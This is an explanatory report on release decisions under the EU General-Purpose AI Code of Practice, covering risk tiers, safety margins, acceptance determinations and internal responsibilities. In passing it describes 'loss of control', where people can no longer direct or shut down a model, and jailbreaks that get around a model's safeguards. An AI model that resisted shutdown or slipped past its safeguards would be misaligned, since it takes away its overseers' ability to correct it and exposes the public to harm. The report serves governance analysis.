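# Release Decisions by AI Developers and AI Office Review under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

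## What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts prepared it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third applies only to the most advanced models. A developer that signs this third chapter (a signatory) promises to release such a model only if the developer itself finds the model's risks acceptable, and to send a report justifying that finding to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office neither approves nor refuses the release. The Code's official page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has the text and a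 list of signatories.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V deals with the general-purpose models on which many of those products run. Its duties bind every developer that places such a model on the market, which in EU law means making it available in the Union for the first time, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. Following the Code is one way to meet these duties. But much of what governs a release in practice appears only in the Code, so the legal effect of signing it matters a good deal.

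### Which models have systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. A systemic risk is one specific to such models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives both definitions in full.

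That definition alone is not enough to classify models, so Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). The Commission can also add a model to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It must adjust the threshold when technical changes, such as more efficient algorithms, make that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

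A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but may challenge the presumption in the same notification by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The Commission then decides whether to accept the arguments, as EY (2025) explains, and it can also designate models that nobody has notified. Article 52 also requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, Taylor Wessing adds. The Commission therefore rules on individual models, sometimes before their release, but only on their classification. A developer whose arguments fail may still release the model, subject to the extra duties of Article 55.

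### Four duties and no permit

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers escape the first two of these duties, but not if their model has systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four more duties. The developer must:

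- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a record of it;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them with possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate;
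- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

A developer can meet all four obligations without asking for permission. Chapter V requires no application, certificate or waiting period. Article 55 does not require the developer to send its risk assessment to the AI Office before release, and the only reporting it requires concerns serious incidents.

This is probably deliberate. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office responsible for testing and assessing certain high-risk AI systems before they reach the market. The rule covers systems in the Office's remit for which the Act already requires third-party assessment. Parliament and Council were also working on Chapter V at the time, but they added no such step for models.

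It is less clear how much duty (b) demands. Article 55 does not specify how far a developer must "mitigate" a risk or what follows if mitigation fails. One could read it as a ban on releasing a model whose risks remain serious, or as a duty only to take reasonable measures before releasing it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), which introduces the first scholarly commentary devoted to the chapter's provisions, general editor Christoph Winter remarks that many of the most consequential ones allow more than one reasonable interpretation. Even under the strict reading, a developer would not need a permit to release a model. It would still judge for itself whether it had mitigated enough, and the Commission would have to show afterwards that it had not.

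The Commission would do so through the AI Office, which is not a separate agency. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff deal with developers day to day, while the Commission makes the formal decisions. National regulators supervise many AI systems, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council restated this in 2026.

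### From duties to a procedure

The Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments, which set out most of the steps in a release decision. A signatory writes a standing document, its Framework, on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. Before releasing a model, it identifies and analyses that model's risks and compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote itself. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it explains the decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each commitment.

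Article 55 contains none of these instruments. The Act's closest equivalent to a release rule is the phrase "assess and mitigate", whereas signatories to the Code promise to withhold a model if they judge its risks unacceptable in their own assessment. That promise is the Code's largest addition to the law, and how strongly it binds signatories depends on the consequences of breaking it.

### What a signature is worth

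Article 56 gives the AI Office the task of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. Their legal effect comes from Article 55(2), which distinguishes three situations:

- A developer may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the four duties, until a harmonised standard is published.
- A developer that complies with a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request) gets a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties. The authority must then take compliance as given unless it can show otherwise.
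- A developer that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Some commentators have confused the first two. LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024), written about the first draft, states that following a code of practice brings a presumption of conformity. But Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to standards and omits it from the sentence on codes. The Code's own statement of objectives also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament and Council confirmed this in July 2026, writing in recital 41 of the amending regulation that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law but is not binding, and this one cites Article 54(2) where it must mean 55(2). However, it agrees with the binding text, and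 no source of law contradicts it.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the Code adequate. Both found that a developer who does what the Code describes will have addressed the requirements of the two articles, but neither decided whether a particular developer has done so for a particular model. The Commission could therefore accept that a signatory followed the Code's steps and still find a breach of Article 55. Because the Code is not binding, a signatory that breaks a commitment does not automatically infringe the Act, but it loses its best evidence of compliance and would need to find other evidence.

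In practice, the benefit of signing is how the European Commission treats signatories. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they enjoy more trust because they are open about their measures. The Commission also promised that, at the start, the AI Office would assume good faith and would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not yet implemented all of them. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and if the Code's text changes, the Commission invites them to sign the new version.

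Until July 2026, Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code by implementing act (a binding decision that fills in the details of a law) and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. Lawyers never settled what this would mean, but it might have made the Code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it. The European Parliament and Council removed the power. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the Act's duties, publishes its assessment, and monitors how well the code works. Article 55(2) still mentions an "approved" code, a leftover from the old procedure, but according to recital 41, developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If a code proves inadequate, Article 56(9) still lets the Commission set common rules by implementing act.

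The amending regulation rewrote only one provision on the duties or the Code, Article 56(6). It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the Commission's powers to investigate and fine model developers. In Articles 75a to 75d, it gives the AI Office new powers over AI systems, including inspections, binding commitments and daily penalties. These are easy to mistake for powers over models.

### Who has signed

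In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Commission does not say which chapters each of the other companies signed. Many of the smaller firms may not have signed the safety chapter, since a company can leave it out if it neither develops a model with systemic risk nor intends to. The developers of the largest models probably signed every chapter, because the Commission identifies only xAI's signature as partial.

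The list of signatories to the Code has become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 names on 1 August 2025. Accexible, a small signatory, was still on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but was gone by September. All the large developers that Euronews named in 2025 remain on the list.

Meta is the only large Western developer that has openly refused to sign the Code. It announced its decision before the first list of signatories came out, and it was still not on the list in September 2026. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on it either.

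These companies have the same four duties. According to the European Commission, a non-signatory must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they achieve compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the Office knows less about how the company works. The Code thus serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Meta could still defend a different method of assessing and mitigating risk, without adopting the Code's rule on release, and the Commission would have to judge that method against the text of Article 55(1) alone.

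### When the rules apply

The duties of Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers releasing new models from that date had to comply immediately. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, obtain access to models or order a recall took effect. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A model released in July 2025 can therefore lawfully stay outside the regime for two years.

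The amending regulation did not change this timetable, although it postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

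## How a developer determines that a risk is acceptable

The AI Act does not specify how far a developer must mitigate a risk. Signatories to the Code decide this themselves by applying the acceptance criteria in their Framework to the model. Measure 4.1 of the Code sets out the procedure, which leads to a finding called the acceptance determination. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes the steps in some detail, but it sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, and no death toll or amount of damage above which a developer must hold a model back.

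### The risks and the evidence

The signatory begins with a list of risks. Four of them are on every list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where a model helps people carry out attacks or cause accidents with such materials;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale;
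- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The signatory must also look for further risks in the areas named in the Act's definition, such as public health and fundamental rights, and it decides which of these are systemic for its model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise that followed a dispute during drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. The four fixed risks cover such rights very little, except under manipulation.

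In its acceptance criteria, the signatory must define tiers for the four fixed risks, but it may use another kind of criterion for any other risk that tiers do not suit. It could therefore apply a vaguer test to discrimination than to cyberattacks, for example, or no test at all if it concludes that the model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

For each risk on the list, the signatory writes scenarios of how harm could come about, gathers outside information, tests the model, and traces the paths from the model's abilities to the harm. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and extra tools, to bring out everything the model can do. Testers must also be at least as skilled as the malicious users in the scenarios. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing time for most risks and methods.

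Measure 3.4 then requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. It can also be in words alone, either as a pair such as "unlikely" and "high" impact or as a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical".

Even a qualitative estimate of risk, such as "moderate", goes further than earlier practice. Henry Papadatos writes in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds and did not estimate the actual risk. But "moderate" has no agreed meaning, so two signatories could use it for very different probabilities of the same attack.

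Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. They also find a lack of specific guidance on how to present estimates for advanced AI so that they stay useful for decisions. Marta Ziosi, the lead author, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. A verbal estimate may well be better than a falsely precise percentage, but nobody can check it against a numerical limit or add it to another estimate.

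### Tiers and what the signatory does with them

A systemic risk tier is a level of risk that the signatory defines mainly by what a model can do. The signatory sets up its tiers, explains how it will use them, and justifies why using them in this way ensures that the risk is acceptable. The Code fixes some parts of this and leaves others open:

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the signatory decides |
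|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Covers probability and severity of harm | Numbers or words, and the scale |
| Tiers | Measurable, defined by capabilities, at least one not yet reached | How many tiers, which tests, where each tier begins |
| Use of the tiers | Description and justification in the Framework | Which tiers are acceptable, and with which mitigations |
| Safety margin | Three sources of uncertainty to consider | Size and method of calculation |
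| Overall risk | A finding on top of those for single risks | How to combine the risks |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, gives examples of tiers. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches one of the loss-of-control tiers when it completes, half of the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

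METR had more trouble defining tiers for the other two fixed risks. Its biological and chemical tier begins when a model significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Nobody can test that directly, so METR presumes that a model is in the tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as three existing models whose developers had already taken precautions. METR cautions that benchmark scores do not clearly show how much harm a model could do in the real world. It left the definition for harmful manipulation blank, although the Code requires a measurable tier for this risk too.

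At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so the signatory has to consider dangers it does not face yet. The signatory may still decide that a model in that tier is acceptable with enough safeguards. It may also revise its Framework to move the tier upwards as its models approach it, but it must then record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version. Papadatos sees the higher tier as a form of pre-commitment, because companies must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable well before release. That is a little too strong, since the signatory can accept a model in the higher tier, and the requirement makes a late change of standard visible and awkward but does not prevent it.

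According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use tiers in two ways. Some stop development or withhold the model when it reaches a certain tier, while others require stronger safeguards at each higher tier. The Code permits both. It requires the Framework to describe, in general terms, the mitigations that each tier makes necessary, so a model can be in a high tier and its risk can still be acceptable.

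Capability is also only a proxy for risk. A model that anyone can download poses a different danger from an equally capable one that its developer monitors on its own servers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, adds that capability tests can miss dangers when a model's abilities are very uneven, and that they show only the minimum a model can do. The memo recommends basing tiers on expected harm where developers can model it, and otherwise on scenarios or capabilities. The Code allows such tiers but does not require them. A signatory must consider its estimate of a risk's probability and severity when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but no rule sets how much weight the estimate must get.

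The Code requires signatories to justify the tiers, but its glossary has no entry for "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria only as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. A justification must therefore rely on something outside the Code, such as the risk limits in another industry or the risk that people already face.

AI developers often judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues point out that if everyone compares each new model with the last one, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

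The Code itself permits this kind of comparison. If a model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model, the signatory may skip some of the work, including the external evaluations. It may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. However, a reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. This should stop a developer from repeatedly justifying a shortened assessment by comparing a new model with a predecessor whose own assessment was shortened.

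### The safety margin and the overall risk

No test is exact, and a model can change after the test. The signatory must therefore include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin has to take account of uncertainty about:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment, for example if testers failed to bring out all the model's abilities (under-elicitation), or if similar assessments proved inaccurate in the past;
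- the mitigations, for example if users find ways around them or switch them off.

The size of the safety margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no formula for it. The Code normally requires tests by independent external evaluators, but a signatory that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them. It must then consider the added uncertainty from the lack of external tests when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Presumably this means a wider margin, though the Code does not say how much wider.

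A developer can also build caution into the measurement. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done any task it declined. Martino Lena (2026) uses this in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* as an example of a value judgement that looks like a technical detail. OpenAI preferred to overestimate a dangerous ability rather than miss it. A developer that counted refusals as failures would need a larger safety margin to be equally careful.

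After judging each risk, the signatory must also judge the overall risk. Traditional risk management sometimes allows one risk to be higher if another falls by at least as much. Measure 4.1 rules this out because it requires each risk to be acceptable as well as the whole. The overall risk is harder to judge when a model has several risks that are each tolerable. If four independent disasters each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be almost 4%. A signatory that uses verbal scores can't do this calculation, because there is no obvious way to combine four "moderate" risks.

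METR confirms that the Code prescribes no method for this step and lists a few options, such as a ceiling of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with risks one at a time and often leave out how they add up. Signatories probably have less established practice to draw on for this step than for any other in Measure 4.1.

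### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A signatory's Framework has a biological risk tier that begins when 30% of novices working with the model succeed at a proxy task, a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. The signatory runs the experiment on a version of the model without safeguards, because it wants to know what the model can do without them. In the experiment, 22% of the novices succeed, with a sampling error of 4 percentage points.

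On the face of it the model is well below the tier. But the testers may not have got the best out of the model, so the signatory adds an allowance for under-elicitation:

- With an allowance of 5 points, the result is 22 + 4 + 5 = 31%, and the model has reached the tier.
- With an allowance of 2 points, the result is 22 + 4 + 2 = 28%, and it has not.

The two allowances differ by 3 points, which is less than the sampling error, yet this difference determines whether the risk is judged acceptable. Nothing in the Code establishes which allowance is right, but the signatory's own record could, since the margin should reflect how accurate similar assessments were in the past. If outside researchers got the company's previous model to score 5 points higher than the company had, soon after its release, an allowance of 2 points would be hard to defend.

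The signatory also chooses how much to allow for sampling error. If the 4 points are one standard error, the signatory tested about 107 novices, and an experiment of that size will understate the true rate by more than 4 points about one time in six. A signatory that wants its margin to be too small only one time in twenty has to add 6.6 points. That brings the total to 30.6% even with the small allowance, which moves the model into the tier. The Code expects large enough samples and proper statistics, but it does not set a confidence level.

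Suppose first that the signatory arrives at 31%. Under some Frameworks, reaching the tier makes the risk unacceptable. Under others, it triggers a set of required mitigations, which the signatory must then put in place. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of users who want advanced help with biology. It must then test whether these safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them. The tests must be more thorough the more the finding that the risk is acceptable depends on the safeguards, and here it depends on them almost entirely.

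Even good test results can support different estimates of the risk. If safeguards stop nine attempts out of ten, a novice who tries once succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 31% without safeguards. But a novice who copies a reliable jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) from the internet still succeeds 31% of the time. The signatory has to decide which figure describes the risk, and its safety margin must allow for circumvention. For a comparable tier, METR proposes the strict condition that thousands of hours of attacks fail to find a jailbreak that works on everything.

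There is some evidence that such caution is necessary. Stanovsky and colleagues, cited in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), found that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20% of cases after trivial changes to the prompt. A signatory that wants to publish the model's parameters for download can also hardly rely on filters and refusals, because users can remove them.

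If the signatory judges the remaining risk acceptable, the model passes even though it is in the 30% tier. If not, the signatory has committed not to proceed until it has added mitigations and reassessed the model. If the 30% tier was the highest in its Framework, the signatory must also define a higher one, because the model has already reached the top tier.

If the signatory instead arrives at 28%, the rules for the tier below apply. These perhaps call for ordinary refusal training and monitoring, and the signatory need not show that stronger safeguards would withstand an attack. But the model is only 2 points short of the higher tier, and a new tool or a better prompting technique could close the gap. The margin should cover such improvements, so a signatory that plans to give the model web search next month should already have allowed for its effect. The Code also requires the signatory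 to act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, and to estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

Two careful developers could therefore get the same 22% from the same experiment and reach different conclusions, both defensible under the Code.

### Who should set the limit

Critics object more to who writes the standard than to the procedure. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the AI Act leaves much of the definition of systemic risk to the companies that create it. Because these companies also have most of the expertise, Carey expects them to prioritise risks they can measure technically, and fears self-regulation "under the guise of compliance". Carey was writing about drafts of the Code. The final version gives fundamental rights a firmer place in risk identification but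 still lets signatories set the acceptance criteria.

Caputo and colleagues point out that each company sets its own risk levels, while the public is exposed to the combined risk from all the companies. They argue that the number of tiers and the cut-offs between them should depend on how much risk society will tolerate, which makes the choice political. They note that companies are making this choice because no one else is.

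In other dangerous industries, an authority sets the limit on acceptable risk. If a failure would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, the US aviation regulator accepts it no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For UK nuclear plants, an annual risk of death per plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Papadatos wants future AI rules to work towards explicit thresholds like these.

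Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describe how certification against such a limit could work in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which that limit applies. A statistical test then checks whether the system's probability of failure stays below the limit. Levy and Perl insist that the first stage is a value judgement that nobody can derive from engineering or delegate to the developer.

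The test takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the AI system gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be transformed to fit one, the tester can use the curve to calculate the probability that a random alteration will cause a mistake. The tester repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and calculates how far the average could be from the true value. On small networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where an exact count is possible, the estimates were less than 1% off and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

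For the risks in the Code, however, the test is of limited use. It is an existing method for measuring a neural network's robustness, which Levy and Perl built into a certification procedure for high-risk systems, using an automatic braking system as their example. The test measures random failures and explicitly excludes deliberate attacks, but three of the Code's four fixed risks largely concern deliberate misuse. When the alterations are typing errors, language models' scores also often fail the statistical check for a normal distribution. The estimates in that experiment were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee does not hold without a normal distribution.

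Showing that a model meets the aviation limit is also impractical. Levy and Perl bound the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires at least ln(1/α) / (2t²) sampled inputs, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong and t is the tolerated error. At 99% confidence, an error of one percentage point requires about 23,000 inputs, and an error of one in a billion requires more than 2 × 10^18. For general-purpose models, the more useful part of the proposal is that an authority chooses the level of risk and the developer shows that its model meets it.

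Defenders of the Code can reply that signatories have less freedom than it seems. Signatories must show a regulator in writing that their criteria ensure acceptable risk, so a company cannot pick a convenient cut-off without explaining it. Martino Lena doubts that this requirement achieves much, because the Code does not specify what counts as an adequate justification or how much a company has to justify.

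Signatories must also keep their Framework at the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. This requirement constrains a signatory's methods much more than the level of risk it accepts, because research can show how to measure a novice's chance of success but not whether a 30% chance is too high.

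Recital (i) of the Code is more helpful on how high a tier should be set. In it, Signatories recognise that all commitments must be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a company set its only unreached tier so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, the tier would be measurable, based on capabilities and not yet reached, as Measure 4.1 requires, but it would defeat the Measure's purpose. The recital gives the AI Office a good argument against such a tier, though it is less helpful in a dispute over whether the tier should begin at 25% or 30%.

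Legal scholars have looked for a standard between a fixed number and free choice. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk under the Act in light of proportionality and the safety-regulation principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". If applied to the Code, this standard would require a signatory to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk any further, even if the model was already below the signatory's own cut-off. This requirement would fit the purpose in recital (i), but Measure 4.1 does not contain it.

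The most common defence of letting developers write their own criteria is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well enough to set a limit. Papadatos wants regulators to set thresholds eventually but concedes that doing so is still difficult for many risks. Ziosi and colleagues add that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate clearly by any method. A threshold that an authority fixed today could also soon refer to an obsolete test, which is why Martino Lena considers fixed standards overly optimistic.

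This is a good argument against a single numerical limit, but it does not show that developers should choose the acceptable level of risk. A measurement that is too uncertain for a regulator to rely on is equally uncertain for a company, which also has a commercial interest in the result. The Code's recital on the precautionary principle favours wider margins in such cases. A regulator could also set the level without using a number. Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on scenarios for risks that nobody can quantify, and a regulator could decide which scenarios are unacceptable and leave the tests to developers.

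Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle at which developers make value judgements. Each developer would have to state what it decided at each point and why, but would remain free to choose.

Even without a new law, the AI Office may be able to limit signatories' freedom to set their own standards for acceptable risk. Under recital (i), signatories must interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the AI Act, and the chairs who drafted the Code asked for ongoing guidance of this kind in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Such guidance could address how large a safety margin should be or where a tier for biological risk should begin. Signatories would still decide whether their risks meet the standard.

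## The commitment not to proceed, and who decides

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory must determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before it goes on developing the model, making it available on the market or using it. If it has not determined this, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must first take measures to ensure that they are acceptable and will remain so.

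The commitment covers use as well as release. Samwald and colleagues define "use" as use by the signatory or by anyone else, so a company whose engineers work with an unreleased model is already using it. "Model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A signatory therefore has to judge any unfiltered copy its research teams run as well as the version it plans to sell.

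However, the commitment is hard to apply before release. The Code requires a full assessment only before the model goes on the market and at certain points afterwards. During training, the signatory runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points that it sets in its Framework, such as a certain amount of computing power or a new stage of development. It must assess the model more thoroughly if the results warrant it. Months of training and internal use can therefore pass without a formal acceptance determination, although Measure 4.2, read literally, requires one for the work to continue. Perhaps the most workable reading is that development may continue unless the lighter tests give reason to think the risk is unacceptable, but the text does not settle this.

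After release, the signatory must repeat the full assessment and decide again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, and generally every six months for its most capable models. If the new finding is negative, the signatory cannot leave the model on the market without taking further action.

### After a negative finding

A signatory that does not find the risks acceptable must:

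1. withhold the model, restrict access to it (for example through licences or usage rules), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
2. add safety or security mitigations;
3. identify and analyse the risks again and make a new acceptance determination.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a process that developers must repeat until all the risks are acceptable (CSET 2025). The Code does not limit the number of rounds. Later rounds can be much shorter than the first, because the signatory may reuse any part of its earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For example, if it adds a filter for questions about biology, it has to test the filter and reassess the biological risk, but it can probably keep its results on cyberattacks.

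The words "as necessary" let the signatory choose the restriction. It might release the model only to vetted customers and widen access as it learns how they use it. If the model runs on the signatory's own servers, it can also cut off access later. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the signatory cannot recall their copies, so the decision to publish the parameters is close to final. The Code suggests holding them back at first as one possible mitigation.

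Under the rule on foreseeable risks, a model can be acceptable today and still not be ready for release. If a planned new tool would make the risk unacceptable, then before proceeding the signatory must add stronger safeguards or drop the plan. The Code does not define "soon", but a signatory that has forecast in its Framework when its models will reach higher tiers would struggle to claim that it was surprised.

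### When the finding is wrong

Measure 4.2 depends on whether the signatory has found the risks acceptable. A signatory that releases a dangerous model after mistakenly finding its risks acceptable has still met the condition as worded.

The duties on method close part of this gap. The finding must follow the procedure in Measure 4.1, and the tiers and the safety margin must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore argue that a careless finding does not count as a finding under Measure 4.1 at all. How far this argument goes depends on the mistake:

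| What went wrong | Does proceeding break Measure 4.2? |
|---|---|
| The signatory found a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway | Yes |
| It left out the safety margin or ignored a test result | Yes, because the finding did not follow Measure 4.1 |
| Its tiers were too lenient or its margin too small | Arguably, if they were not "appropriate" |
| It overlooked a risk | Arguably, if a proper search would have found it |
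| It followed every step carefully and was still wrong | No |

The duty to justify the finding does little to prevent honest mistakes, because a well-reasoned justification can still be wrong. But it does put the signatory's reasoning on record, so it can be checked against later evidence. If better tests show that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, the signatory must assess the model again, and Measure 4.2 applies to the new finding. Until then, the model can stay on the market and may do harm.

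Other parts of the Code that seem stricter also rely on the signatory's own determination. In Commitment 5, for example, signatories promise mitigations that ensure the risks "are acceptable", but what counts as acceptable is what the signatory determines under Commitment 4. The duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks does not depend on that determination, so the Commission would have a better case under Article 55 against a signatory that was careful but wrong.

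A company may also be tempted to reach a convenient finding. CSET considers it critical that signatories define their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. This order is also usual in risk management. Ziosi and colleagues describe organisations setting their criteria at the planning stage, before they identify or analyse any risks.

The Code's timetable is looser than that. A signatory must have approved its Framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of the model, and no later than two weeks before release. A signatory that notifies the Commission early in training will have its criteria in place before the final tests, but one that notifies it late may already know most of the results when it approves the criteria. It is unclear whether a revision to an existing Framework must also be final two weeks before release.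 CSET's argument therefore works best for companies that already have a Framework and do not change it.

### Who decides inside the company

Measure 4.2 does not specify who in the company makes the proceed decision. The closest the Code comes is Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities and describes who would normally hold them:

| Responsibility | Task | Who would normally hold it |
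|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the core business, such as the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Support and monitor risk management, and conduct risk assessments | An executive who does not run the core business, such as a chief risk officer |
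| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the processes are adequate | For example the head of internal audit, with outside auditors as appropriate |

Giving the head of product ownership of the risk stops the people who run research and products, whose decisions create that risk, from treating safety as another department's job. The head of product probably wants the release more than anyone, so somebody else does the monitoring as a safeguard. Banks divide responsibility in a similar way.

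The Code does not require that separation. It presumes that a signatory has fulfilled Measure 8.1 if the signatory adopts the whole arrangement and the arrangement is appropriate for the risks of its models. A signatory may divide the responsibilities differently to suit its structure, but it must then show that its arrangement is adequate. Smaller companies can rely on the presumption with a simpler arrangement, in which one board member may be primarily responsible for oversight and one executive supports and monitors risk management. The rule that this executive must not also run research or products does not seem to apply to smaller companies.

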